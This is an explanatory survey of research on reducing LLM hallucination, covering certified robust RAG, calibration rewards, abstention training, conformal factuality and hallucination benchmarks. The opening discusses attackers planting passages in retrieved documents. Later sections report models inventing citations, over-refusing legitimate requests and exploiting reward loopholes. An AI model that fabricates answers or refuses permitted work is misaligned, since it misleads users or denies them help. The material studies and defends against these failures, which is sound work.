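*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024) changes how the system reads documents instead. In ordinary retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the model answers from all the retrieved passages together, so one planted passage can change the whole response. The paper's method, RobustRAG, divides the passages into groups, has the model answer from each group alone, and then combines the answers. A planted passage can then affect only the answer from its own group.

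A simple vote shows how this leads to a guarantee. Suppose the system retrieves ten passages and reads each one alone. Seven answers say 1931, two say 1932 and one finds no date. If an attacker replaces two of the passages, 1931 can lose at most two votes and 1932 can gain at most two, so 1931 still wins by five to four. With three replacements, 1932 could win by five to four. In general, an attacker who controls m passages cannot change the outcome if

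votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up > 2m.

Here the lead is five, so the answer is certified for m = 2. RobustRAG itself needs more than a vote, because free text is harder to combine than years. "Mount Everest" and "Sagarmatha" are both right answers to a question about the highest mountain, but a plain count would treat them as different answers. The paper proposes two aggregation methods to handle such variation.

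A robustness certificate is a proof about every possible attack within a stated limit. In the example, it covers any text an attacker could put into any two of the ten passages, including attacks nobody has invented yet. Testing can't provide such a proof, because testers can try only a finite number of attacks.

But the certificate guarantees only that the answer won't change, and a stable answer may still be false. If seven honest passages mistakenly say 1932, the system will certify 1932. The certificate also assumes that an attacker controls at most two of the retrieved passages, so it fails if someone publishes the same falsehood on ten websites and more than two of those pages are retrieved. It doesn't cover reworded questions either, because rewording could retrieve different passages or change how the model interprets the same ones. Other methods guarantee an average error rate over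 many questions by letting the system abstain, but that guarantee doesn't cover an attack on a single question.

Reading passages separately can also make answers worse when nobody is attacking, because the model can't combine information across passages. For example, it may need one passage about the bridge and another about the railway station to say which is older. The system in the example also has to run the model ten times instead of once. Grouping the passages in pairs would halve the number of runs and let the model combine some information, but a planted passage could then also spoil the contribution of the passage it is paired with. If the five votes split four to one, the certificate would cover only one planted passage.

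### Disturbances missing from training

Developers can train a model only on the disturbances they think of, so the training is more useful if its gains carry over to others. Sharma and colleagues did not train any models, but their results give some reason to doubt that the gains will carry over. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B stopped giving an answer that was faithful to the document after each of three kinds of change.

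| Change to the question | Financial documents | General topics | Deliberately false documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms for single words | 0% | 0% | 11% |
| Full rewording | 34% | 20% | 61% |
| Up to three extra tokens with no meaning | 64% | 53% | 64% |

Stability under one kind of change was a poor guide to stability under another. On financial documents and general topics, the model appeared almost perfectly stable when tested with synonyms, but adding a few meaningless tokens disrupted more than half of its answers. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the researchers used a different search method for each kind of change, and the search for synonyms may have been weaker. Across the open models, a third of the failures caused by extra tokens also involved abstention.

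A developer could test whether training transfers by leaving one kind of disturbance, such as full rewordings, out of training and then measuring the model on it. *Do I Really Know?* (2026) provides related but weaker evidence. Its method, VERIFY, trains a model to reason explicitly about whether its own answer is valid. Training on one dataset also reduced hallucination on others, and the model still answered most of the questions it had answered before. But the other datasets contained new questions, not new kinds of disturbance, and all the tests used short factual questions.

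The same evaluation should include ordinary questions with accurate documents, scored for accuracy and the share of questions answered. A model that refuses anything unusual will look robust to false premises, and one that ignores its documents will look robust to misleading ones. On ordinary questions, the first model would decline too often and the second would repeat outdated facts.

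## Training models to decline and to report their confidence

To decline at the right times, a model must estimate how likely it is to be right. In selective answering, the system uses this estimate as a confidence score and shows an answer only if its score reaches a threshold.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions. It states 95% confidence on 300 of them, 80% on 200, 60% on 200, 40% on 150 and 20% on the last 150, and at each level it is right as often as it claims. (The numbers are invented.)

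| Lowest confidence shown | Coverage | Right answers shown | Wrong answers shown | Wrong, of answers shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No threshold | 100% | 655 | 345 | 34.5% |
| 40% | 85% | 625 | 225 | 26.5% |
| 60% | 70% | 565 | 135 | 19.3% |
| 80% | 50% | 445 | 55 | 11.0% |
| 95% | 30% | 285 | 15 | 5.0% |

As the confidence threshold rises, the model loses more right answers for each error it avoids. A threshold of 40% removes 120 wrong answers and only 30 right ones. Raising the threshold from 80% to 95% removes 40 wrong answers and 160 right ones, or four right answers for every error avoided. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm an error does, which the penalty in Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule represents.

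### Measuring calibration

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts answers into bins by stated confidence, then compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that were right:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |share right − average confidence|.

Suppose a model assigns 90% confidence to 100 answers, of which 70 are correct, and 60% confidence to another 100, of which 50 are correct. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.20 and 0.10, which average to an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.15.

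A low ECE doesn't guarantee useful confidence scores. The model in the table is right on 65.5% of questions. If it stated 65.5% confidence every time, its ECE would still be zero, but a threshold could only show every answer or none. The Brier score distinguishes the two cases. It is the average of (q − a)², where q is the stated confidence and a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. The model in the table scores 0.154, and one that always stated 65.5% would score 0.226. Their AUROCs, which measure only how well the scores rank right answers above wrong ones, are 0.83 and 0.50.

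A developer who can choose a confidence threshold by testing it on labelled examples mainly needs a high AUROC. A low ECE matters more when readers see the model's confidence, or when the developer sets the threshold at 80% on the assumption that answers given with 80% confidence are correct 80% of the time.

### Early training on "I am unsure"

Ordinary fine-tuning gives a model the right answer to every training question, including those whose answers it never learned. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) argued that this teaches the model to guess, and proposed a three-step alternative.

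1. The model answers every training question once.
2. The developer adds "I am sure" to the reference answer if the model was right and "I am unsure" if it was wrong.
3. The model trains on the questions with these extended answers.

Zhang and colleagues tested R-Tuning on three early open models of 3 to 13 billion parameters. They measured average precision, which is high when a model's most confident answers are its right ones. R-Tuning scored higher than ordinary fine-tuning in 10 of 12 comparisons on single datasets, though three of those gains were smaller than half a point. The largest model's average precision on familiar MMLU subjects rose from 51.9 to 68.9. On one set of unfamiliar subjects, however, the middle-sized model's score dropped from 78.1 to 74.6.

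R-Tuning also reports higher accuracy on the questions the model was willing to answer, but that figure ignores how many questions it declined. The labels are also crude, because a model that guesses blindly among four options will be right a quarter of the time, and R-Tuning will then teach it to be sure of those lucky guesses. A variant that generally scored higher asks each question ten times and marks the half of the questions with the most varied answers as unsure, which is close to the idea behind semantic entropy.

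### Rewarding calibrated confidence

R-Tuning labels each question once, before training changes what the model can do. Reinforcement learning scores new answers throughout training, so the stated confidence has to keep up with the model's ability. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, introduced a method of this kind called RLCR. The model reasons, answers, and then states a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward is

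reward = a − (q − a)²,

where a is again 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer with full confidence earns 1, a wrong answer with full confidence earns −1, and a wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0.

Suppose that, given what the model knows, there is a 40% chance that the bridge opened in 1931. If the model answers 1931 with 40% confidence, it scores 0.16 on average, but if it states 90%, it averages −0.09. Answering 1932, which has a 35% chance of being right, averages at most 0.12. In general, an answer with probability p of being right averages at most p², and it reaches p² only if the model states p as its confidence. The model therefore does best by giving the most likely answer and stating its true probability.

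Some other scoring rules lack this property. With a logarithmic penalty instead of the squared one, answering 1931 would score at most −0.27, while giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating zero confidence would score 0. Some earlier methods have the same loophole because they reward only calibration.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 examples from HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two passages. They removed one or both of those passages from two-thirds of the examples, so the supplied text often lacked the answer. They then tested the model on HotpotQA and six other datasets, including SimpleQA, TriviaQA and mathematics problems. In the table, "ordinary reward" means 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. The classifier is a second model of the same size, trained to predict whether the first model's answers are right.

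| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Accuracy on other tasks | ECE on other tasks | AUROC on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Ordinary reward plus classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

After ordinary training, the ECE equals the error rate on both sets of tasks, and the AUROC on the other tasks is no better than chance. A model that claimed near-certainty every time would get these figures. RLCR made the stated confidence informative while barely reducing accuracy.

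The RLCR model still got HotpotQA questions wrong about as often as the comparison model, so hallucinations become rarer only if the system withholds low-confidence answers or turns them into admissions of doubt. On unfamiliar tasks, the model's stated confidence was still off by 21 percentage points on average. It also sometimes assigned contradictory answers to the same question confidence levels that added up to more than 100%.

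In a second experiment, on mathematics problems, RLCR and the classifier both reached an ECE of 0.10, but the classifier ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.78 compared with 0.67 for RLCR. Briefly fine-tuning the model on example analyses before RLCR also produced an AUROC of 0.78, but accuracy on other subjects fell from 50.9% to 43.8%.

The reward mattered more than the extra reasoning about uncertainty. Prompting the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model scored 0.09 even when told to skip the analysis, which cut its token use by more than half. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends this approach by also using the confidence the model expresses during its reasoning.

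### Rewarding abstention

A developer can instead reward the decision to decline. Many methods sample several responses to the same question and reinforce those that score above the group's average. *TruthRL* (2025) points out that if the reward only separates right answers from everything else, declining and inventing an answer both score −1, so the model doesn't learn to prefer one over the other. *TruthRL* instead gives 0 for declining and −1 for a hallucination.

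Giving a reward of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for a refusal favours declining when wrong answers outnumber right ones. If four responses contain one right answer, two wrong ones and one refusal, the average reward is −0.25, and training reinforces the refusal because its reward is above the average. If two are right, one is wrong and one is a refusal, the average is 0.25, and training discourages the refusal.

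*To Answer or to Abstain*, published in July 2026, trains agents that search for information before answering. It varies the reward for declining by question, which is less simple than using a fixed reward. It estimates the agent's chance p of answering each question correctly and gives a reward of 1 − p for declining, so the agent gets a larger reward for declining questions it usually gets wrong than those it usually gets right. An adjustable factor can make the agent more willing to answer, and a further penalty discourages it from declining everything.

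Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this danger in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*. Their reward is 1 for success, c for declining and 0 for an error, with c between 0 and 1. To maximize its expected reward, a model should decline whenever its chance of success is below c. They first tested this reward on a small network that had to solve a maze or retreat to a safe square. With one standard training method, the network almost stopped retreating when c was 0.1, and it soon retreated every time when c was set to any tested value of 0.3 or more.

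The reason is that a model can learn only from outcomes that it sometimes produces. If it declines 98% of the time and succeeds 1% of the time, doubling its successes barely changes the average reward, so the pressure to do so is tiny. Arora and colleagues' method, GracefulRL, maximises a different quantity for each question:

(1 − c) × log(chance of success) + c × log(1 − chance of error).

The logarithm depends on proportional changes. With c = 0.4, a model that raises its chance of success from 1% to 2% by declining less often adds 0.006 to its average reward, but about 0.42 to this quantity.

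They then trained two small Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on mathematics problems. Each prompt ended with an instruction that matched one of five values of c, from always attempting an answer (c = 0) to being "quite careful" (c = 0.8). A user can therefore choose the level of caution without retraining. Both models got more answers right at lower error rates than models trained with RLCR that declined to answer when their confidence fell below a threshold.

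On AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, the most cautious setting cut wrong answers from 79.1% of questions to 8.9%, while right answers fell by 3.1 percentage points. The model had been right on at most 20.9% of questions, so it lost at least 15% of its right answers. In the cautious setting it was right on at most 17.8% of questions, so at least a third of the answers it gave were still wrong. If it had answered only when its chance of success was above 80%, fewer than a fifth of its answers would have been wrong.

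The new objective may be partly responsible. Under the original reward, a model with a 40% chance of success should always decline when c = 0.8. Under GracefulRL's objective, if such a model can't tell which attempts will succeed, it does best by still answering a third of the time. The logarithm in the objective prevents constant refusal but also leaves some incentive to guess.

Other papers also support tuning the reward for declining carefully. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards reduced wrong answers without severely reducing performance, especially in larger models. *KARL* (2026) says that methods that explicitly reward declining, such as *TruthRL*, reduce hallucination, but that the trained models still decline too often and are less accurate overall. *Abstain-R1* (2026) adds a clarification after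 the refusal, which could help users who left out a detail.

### Reasoning training and unanswerable questions

Some questions have no answer because they lack necessary information. One question in *AbstentionBench* asks how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight. The standard training for reasoning has tended to make models worse at noticing such gaps, even though more reasoning should help.

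*AbstentionBench* compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, with the ordinary chat models they were built from. The reasoning models were better at answering questions, but the share of unanswerable questions they declined was 24% lower on average. They were worse at declining even in mathematics and science, the subjects their training emphasised. Letting s1.1 reason for longer made it more accurate, but it became no better at abstaining and sometimes became worse. Both models often expressed doubt in their reasoning but not in their final answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable, but their answers do not reflect this.

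Two models are limited evidence for a general claim, but a separate comparison in *AbstentionBench* also supports it. The developers of Tülu 3, an open model family, published a copy of the model from each stage of training. The first two stages, which used example conversations and human preferences, improved abstention in most categories. The last stage, which rewarded answers that a program could verify, reduced abstention.

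*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) measured the same effect in four small models before and after training on competition mathematics. For example, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards.

Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions. A language model made these by changing existing problems, for instance by deleting the fact that a series of consecutive numbers starts at 1. The model being trained received a reward of 1 for solving an answerable problem or for responding "I don't know" to an unanswerable one, and 0 otherwise. The table compares ordinary training with training on the mixed problems.

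| Model | Unanswerable word problems declined | Unanswerable factual questions declined | GSM8K accuracy | AMC 2023 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% | 57% → 47% |

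GSM8K contains school word problems, and AMC is a harder competition with only 40 questions. The smallest model needed a larger share of unanswerable problems, about 30%, before it reliably declined them.

The test of factual questions, like BullshitBench, contained only questions that a model should decline, such as where all aliens are located. The rise on this test looks impressive because the added training problems were all mathematical, but without answerable questions, nobody can tell how much of the 99% reflects judgement rather than blanket refusal. Shi and colleagues also conclude that the models learned to recognise the limits of their own knowledge. Their reward doesn't directly teach this, because declining an answerable problem that is too hard earns nothing, just like a wrong answer. Their reward teaches models to spot missing information. GracefulRL's reward also covers problems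 beyond a model's ability.

Two of the researchers checked a sample of the modified problems and found that about 87% were properly unanswerable. Training on the rest may have taught the models to decline problems they could solve, which could explain part of the lost accuracy.

Newer reasoning models still have this weakness. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, tested models of 4 to 32 billion parameters from six families. The reasoning versions were worse at declining unanswerable questions than at answering answerable ones, while the chat versions were better at declining on average. The reasoning models also did worse than 83 human participants. These models usually identified the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning but kept trying to solve the problem.

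Tsvilodub and colleagues therefore added a penalty for reasoning that continues after this point. In models of 4 and 8 billion parameters, abstention performance rose by 14.7% on average and the reasoning became 44% shorter, while the models could still answer complete questions. The training and test questions were different but came from the same two benchmarks, so the gain may be smaller elsewhere. Even so, the result suggests that the damage comes from what the reward leaves out and isn't an unavoidable effect of reasoning.

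Changing the prompt can improve abstention without any training. In *AbstentionBench*, a system prompt describing when to abstain improved both chat and reasoning models with little increase in unnecessary refusals. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) gave Claude agents multiple-choice questions about scientific data, then withdrew the data. Adding an answer option for insufficient data raised the agents' sensitivity to the withdrawal from 0.25 to 0.44, although they still answered some questions by elimination. Current models differ widely in how well they abstain. In *CausalDS* (2026), a test of causal reasoning in data analysis, pass rates on one group of questions that called for abstention ranged from 20.5% to 100%, even though most models got all the answerable questions right.

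### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

A model's confidence can be wrong, so a 90% confidence threshold doesn't ensure that 90% of the answers are right. Conformal methods set the threshold from labelled examples instead. They work with any scoring method, though a poor one makes the system withhold more answers.

*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) applies this idea to long answers. The system splits an answer into claims, scores each one and deletes those that score below a cutoff the developer chooses.

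1. Collect n questions, have the model answer them, and label every claim as supported or not.
2. For each answer, find the lowest cutoff that would have removed all its false claims. This is roughly the score of its most convincing false claim.
3. Sort these n numbers from lowest to highest.
4. For a target error rate α, use the number in position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up.

With 99 examples and an error target of 10%, the developer uses the 90th smallest score, because 100 × 0.9 = 90. If that score is 0.72, the system deletes every claim scoring 0.72 or less from future answers.

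The guarantee comes from a symmetry between the new question and the 99 examples. The new question also has a lowest safe cutoff, although nobody knows it. If the question comes from the same source as the examples, its cutoff is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being in the lowest 90 places, in which case a cutoff of 0.72 removes every false claim. This argument doesn't depend on how the model works or what the scores mean, but the number of examples matters. With only eight, the formula requires the ninth smallest score, which doesn't exist, so the system would have to delete everything.

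Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4, with 50 questions from each of three datasets. The best practical way they found to score a claim was to generate five more answers and count how many contained it. Only about a quarter of GPT-4's short biographies were free of false claims, and deleting about half the claims raised this to around 80%. Removing a quarter of the claims raised the share of answers without false claims by about 15 percentage points on questions from Google searches, and removing a tenth raised it by about as much on mathematics problems. In one biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy, the system deleted his birth date and award nominations but kept his career at *The Globe and Mail*.

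The method deletes some true claims. Its score, like semantic entropy, also fails to detect errors that the model repeats. The method compensates by raising the cutoff, so it will delete most of the text from a model that repeats many errors.

The guarantee also covers all questions, including those the system declines, and it counts an empty answer as a success because it contains no false claims. Suppose a system applies the same method to 100 short questions, declines 85, and answers 5 correctly and 10 incorrectly. It meets a 10% error target, yet two-thirds of the answers users see are wrong. A developer therefore has to report coverage, the share of questions answered, alongside the guarantee.

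The 90% is also an average over possible sets of calibration examples. A particular set may, by chance, produce a cutoff that is too low. With 99 examples, the true success rate typically varies by about 3 percentage points around the target, and it varies more with fewer examples.

### Why the guarantee fails under distribution shift

The argument about the 100 places requires the new question to be interchangeable with the calibration examples. If a developer calibrates a system on biographies of well-known people and users then ask about obscure ones, the model may make more false claims and score them higher. Suppose 30% of the new answers contain a false claim that scores above 0.72. The system will then succeed only 70% of the time, although the calculated rate is still 90%. The method gives the developer no warning of this, because it uses no labels from the new questions.

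A new model version or a different prompt can break the guarantee in the same way, since either can change the claims and their scores. The developer then needs fresh labelled examples, which take a lot of work to produce because someone has to check every claim. Mohri and Hashimoto labelled their data themselves after finding extensive errors in earlier labels from crowd workers.

Even without any shift, the guarantee doesn't apply to each kind of question separately. If three-quarters of the questions are easy and the system succeeds on 98% of them, it can reach 90% overall while succeeding on only 66% of the hard ones. Someone who asks mostly about rare diseases could therefore see more than three times the promised error rate. The developer could calibrate separately on questions about rare diseases, but would need enough labelled examples of them.

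## How far measured hallucination has fallen

Developers of commercial models say little about whether they use these training methods, but outside evaluators test the models they release. On AA-Omniscience, the hallucination rate of Google's leading model fell from 88% to 50% from one version to the next, and later versions have much lower rates. Other developers' progress has been less steady, and OpenAI's flagship of November 2026 has a higher rate than its predecessor. Artificial Analysis changed the benchmark's questions in October 2026, so rates from before and after that date are not directly comparable.

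### AA-Omniscience before the change of questions

The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that when the test came out in November 2025, only four of the 40 models tested gave more right answers than wrong ones. Gemini 3 Pro came first with an index of 13, mainly because it answered more questions correctly than the others.

The table shows results on that first version of the test. The last column converts the hallucination rate, which leaves out correctly answered questions, into wrong answers per 100 questions. For the last three models, that number is the highest consistent with the rate.

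| Model | Right | Hallucination rate | Wrong, per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 56% | 88% | 39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 55% | 50% | 23 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 86% | 37 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | – | 36% | at most 36 |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 54% | at most 54 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | – | 15% | at most 15 |

The accuracy figures for the two older Gemini models come from Artificial Analysis. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* gives the 38-point difference between their hallucination rates. The Decoder reported the results for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026. The last two rates are from Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'*.

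Gemini 3.1 Pro made about 16 fewer errors per 100 questions than Gemini 3 Pro and gave only one fewer right answer. Since accuracy didn't rise, the newer model must have declined many questions that the older one got wrong, rather than answering them correctly. When Obeso and colleagues used probes to make Llama 3.3 70B decline questions on a different test, the model lost about half of its right answers in achieving a meaningful reduction in hallucinations.

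The improvement may not extend to other tasks such as fact-checking, which takes different skills from knowing when to decline a question. In an informal fact-checking test by The Decoder, Gemini 3.1 Pro could verify only about a quarter of the statements. It verified fewer than Gemini 3 Pro and did much worse than Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2.

GPT-5.5 was the most accurate model on AA-Omniscience when it came out. It answered slightly more questions correctly than Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it also gave 14 more wrong answers per 100 questions because it rarely declined to answer. According to The Decoder, it scored 14 points higher than GPT-5.4, mostly through better recall. OpenAI's next large improvement was in declining to answer more often. GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate on the same questions was 54%, 32 points lower than GPT-5.5's.

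A model that knows very little can also have a low hallucination rate. In June 2026, the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. According to Artificial Analysis, the lowest rate two months earlier was 17%, for a version of xAI's Grok 4.20.

Model size doesn't explain the differences well. *Bigger models are not the way* (arrowtsx, 2026), a personal blog post, compares DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters and a hallucination rate of 94%, with GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion parameters and a rate of 28%. arrowtsx infers that large models learn to always have an answer. A comparison of two models from different companies is weak evidence for this, because their training may differ in many other ways.

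### The revised questions

Artificial Analysis (2026) removed its published questions and the easy ones, added new questions, and corrected ambiguous or faulty ones. Overall scores fell by only 2 points on average, with a median drop of 0.6, but Gemini 4 Argon's hallucination rate fell from 15% to 4% and GPT-6 Astra's from 54% to 50%.

The corrections may explain part of Argon's fall from 15% on the old questions to 4% on the new ones. If a reference answer is wrong, the test counts a correct reply as a hallucination. Such mistakes add a few errors to every model's total, but they make up a much larger share of the total when a model makes few errors of its own. Whatever the cause, comparing Gemini 3.1 Pro's 50% on the old questions with Argon's 4% on the new ones would overstate Google's progress. On the old questions, the rate fell from 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 15% for Argon.

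Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives results for Argon's successor. The last column of the next table shows the score with three points deducted for each wrong answer, instead of one as in the net score. The figures for the two Claude models come from both that article and Artificial Analysis' leaderboard. Several numbers are calculated from the published ones and rounded.

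| Model | Hallucination rate | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Net score | Score with penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 48 | 2 | 50 | 46 | 42 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 58 | 5 | 37 | 54 | 44 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 65 | 17 | 17 | 48 | 13 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 69% | 68 | 22 | 10 | 46 | 2 |

Argon and Fable 5.1 have the same net score, but Fable 5.1 gives 20 more right answers and about eleven times as many wrong ones. Someone who can easily check each answer may prefer Fable 5.1. Argon should be preferred by someone who will act on the answers without checking them, as long as they can accept that it leaves half of these questions unanswered.

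Argon's low hallucination rate therefore comes mainly from abstention. Carbon declines less often, and its hallucination rate is nearly three times as high, but per 100 questions it gives only two or three more wrong answers than Argon, and ten more right ones. Carbon is the better model unless a wrong answer does at least about four times as much harm as a right answer does good. If a right answer earned one point and a wrong answer lost nine, Argon would lead by 29 to 16.

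Press reports have confused these measures. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) calls Carbon the model least likely to hallucinate, but Carbon leads on the net score, and Argon has a lower hallucination rate. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, gives Carbon a rate of 4.2%, while Artificial Analysis gives it 11%. Voss describes the 4.2% as the lowest rate among models that answer at least 45% of the questions correctly. That description fits Argon, which has a rate of 4% and an accuracy of 48%, so the article probably attributed Argon's figure to Carbon.

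Newer models have not always improved on this measure. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published on 17 November, puts the hallucination rate at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. GPT-6 Astra's rate was 50% on the same version of the test. But GPT-6.2 Astra has the second-highest accuracy, after Claude Fable 5.2, and a more accurate model has fewer questions left to get wrong. If accuracy had risen from 60% to 66%, for example, the old and new models would each be wrong on about 20 of every 100 questions. With a smaller gain, the new model would make more errors.

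### Long answers with references

AA-Omniscience consists of short questions that models answer without a search tool. HalluHard, from researchers in Switzerland and Germany, is closer to how people use chatbots for professional work. It has 950 opening questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming. A second model plays the user and generates two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns.

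According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and about 30% with it, the lowest rate of any configuration tested. Search helped GPT-5.2 Thinking less, lowering its rate from 53.8% to 38.2%. The Decoder doesn't define "case", so these percentages are more useful for comparing models than for estimating how many sentences in an answer are false.

For each cited claim, HalluHard checks whether the reference exists and whether the source supports what the model wrote. The table gives the two error rates for research questions.

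| Model | Reference doesn't exist | Source doesn't support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 7.0% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, with search | 6.4% | 51.6% |

With search, Claude invented about four-fifths fewer references, and its unsupported claims fell by about two-thirds. An invented reference presumably counts in both columns, because a source that doesn't exist can't support anything. If so, the share of claims whose reference is real but doesn't support them fell by about half, from about 45% to 23%. For GPT-5.2 Thinking with search, that share was still about 45%.

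Search makes errors rarer, but readers are probably more likely to miss those that remain. A reader can catch an invented reference by looking up its title, but has to read a real one to find that it doesn't support the claim. Participants in Kim and colleagues' study seldom opened the sources they were offered.

Models also did worse as conversations went on. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared later, because the model works from the whole conversation, including its own mistakes. In programming, though, models made fewer errors in later turns. The researchers suspect this is because the requests narrowed from building a whole program to fixing one function.

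Larger models hallucinated less. The rate fell from 85.1% for GPT-5-nano to 71.8% for GPT-5, and from 79.5% for the smallest version of Claude to 60% for the largest. Reasoning before answering helped some models, but longer reasoning also led to longer answers with more claims that could be false. DeepSeek's reasoning model did no better than its ordinary chat model.

In a separate test with 350 short questions, models tended to decline to answer when asked about things that don't exist. They hallucinated far more often about obscure real things, such as rarely cited papers and artworks in local galleries. Lindsey and colleagues' account of half-familiar names would predict this.

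A model can decline a short question it can't answer and still fill a long answer with unsupported details. A low hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience is therefore weak evidence that a model's reports are reliable.

Models of the same generation as those HalluHard tested score much better on short questions with one findable answer. With web search, GPT-5 Thinking answered 95.1% of SimpleQA questions correctly. The Decoder estimates that about 3% of the test's questions are faulty, so there is almost no room left to improve. Search has largely solved this kind of question, but long answers about specialised subjects remain much less reliable.

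### Developers' own figures

Google says Gemini 4 Argon's hallucination rates are down by more than two-thirds, according to a summary of its safety report on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi. Outside results for AA-Omniscience are consistent with this, showing a 70% reduction from Gemini 3.1 Pro's 50% to Argon's 15%. But Mowshowitz complains that Google sometimes compares Argon with Gemini 3.1 Pro and sometimes with Gemini 3.8 Flash, a smaller model, so that Argon always comes out ahead.

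OpenAI also reports on hallucination when it releases a model. *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, and *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) each have a section on hallucinations and another on performance in cases that users flagged. Flagged cases show how a model handles real requests, but they are a poor sample of severe hallucinations, because users can flag only the errors they notice.

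In late November 2026, OpenAI introduced a version of GPT-6.2 for everyday conversations in ChatGPT. Geekweek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić*, a Polish news article, reports that this version hallucinates considerably less, and that it refuses slightly more legitimate requests in a test of difficult prompts. This need not conflict with GPT-6.2 Astra's higher hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience, because the ChatGPT version is a separate model and OpenAI's tests measure different things. ChatGPT users can't infer much about one model from the other's result.

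Some tests now take severity into account. In Harvey LAB-AA, a set of 120 private legal tasks, three judges grade each piece of work against detailed criteria. Artificial Analysis also has the work checked against the source documents, and a single material hallucination reduces the mark to zero even if the work meets every other requirement. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra passes more than twice as often as Claude Fable 5.2. But work can also fail for missing a requirement, so a higher pass rate doesn't establish that GPT-6.2 Astra hallucinates less.

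### Invented citations in court

Court filings are one of the few places where the harm from hallucinations leaves a public record. A lawyer who asks a chatbot for precedents may receive invented cases and submit them to a judge. Voss reports that a public tracker had identified 1,598 US cases involving citations fabricated by AI by June 2026, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. In one of them, the court sanctioned lawyers more than $110,000 after they submitted 15 nonexistent cases and eight invented quotations. The same article seems to have confused two Gemini models, so these figures may also be unreliable.

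An eightfold rise doesn't mean that models invent more cases than they used to. The number of new entries depends on three things:

new cases = filings prepared with AI × share with an invented citation × share that someone detects and records.

Suppose lawyers prepare 100,000 filings with AI in the first year, 0.4% of them contain an invented citation, and the tracker records half of those. It will gain 200 cases. In the second year, lawyers prepare a million filings, only 0.2% contain an invented citation, and the tracker records 70% of them because judges and opposing lawyers have learned to look. It will then gain 1,400 cases, even though the rate per filing has halved. (All these numbers are invented, but they produce roughly the totals that Voss reports.)

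The tracker shows that serious errors still get past professionals who have a strong reason to check. It can't show whether the rate per filing has risen or fallen, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI. Many lawyers may use older or cheaper models, so improvements in the best ones will take time to reach the courts.

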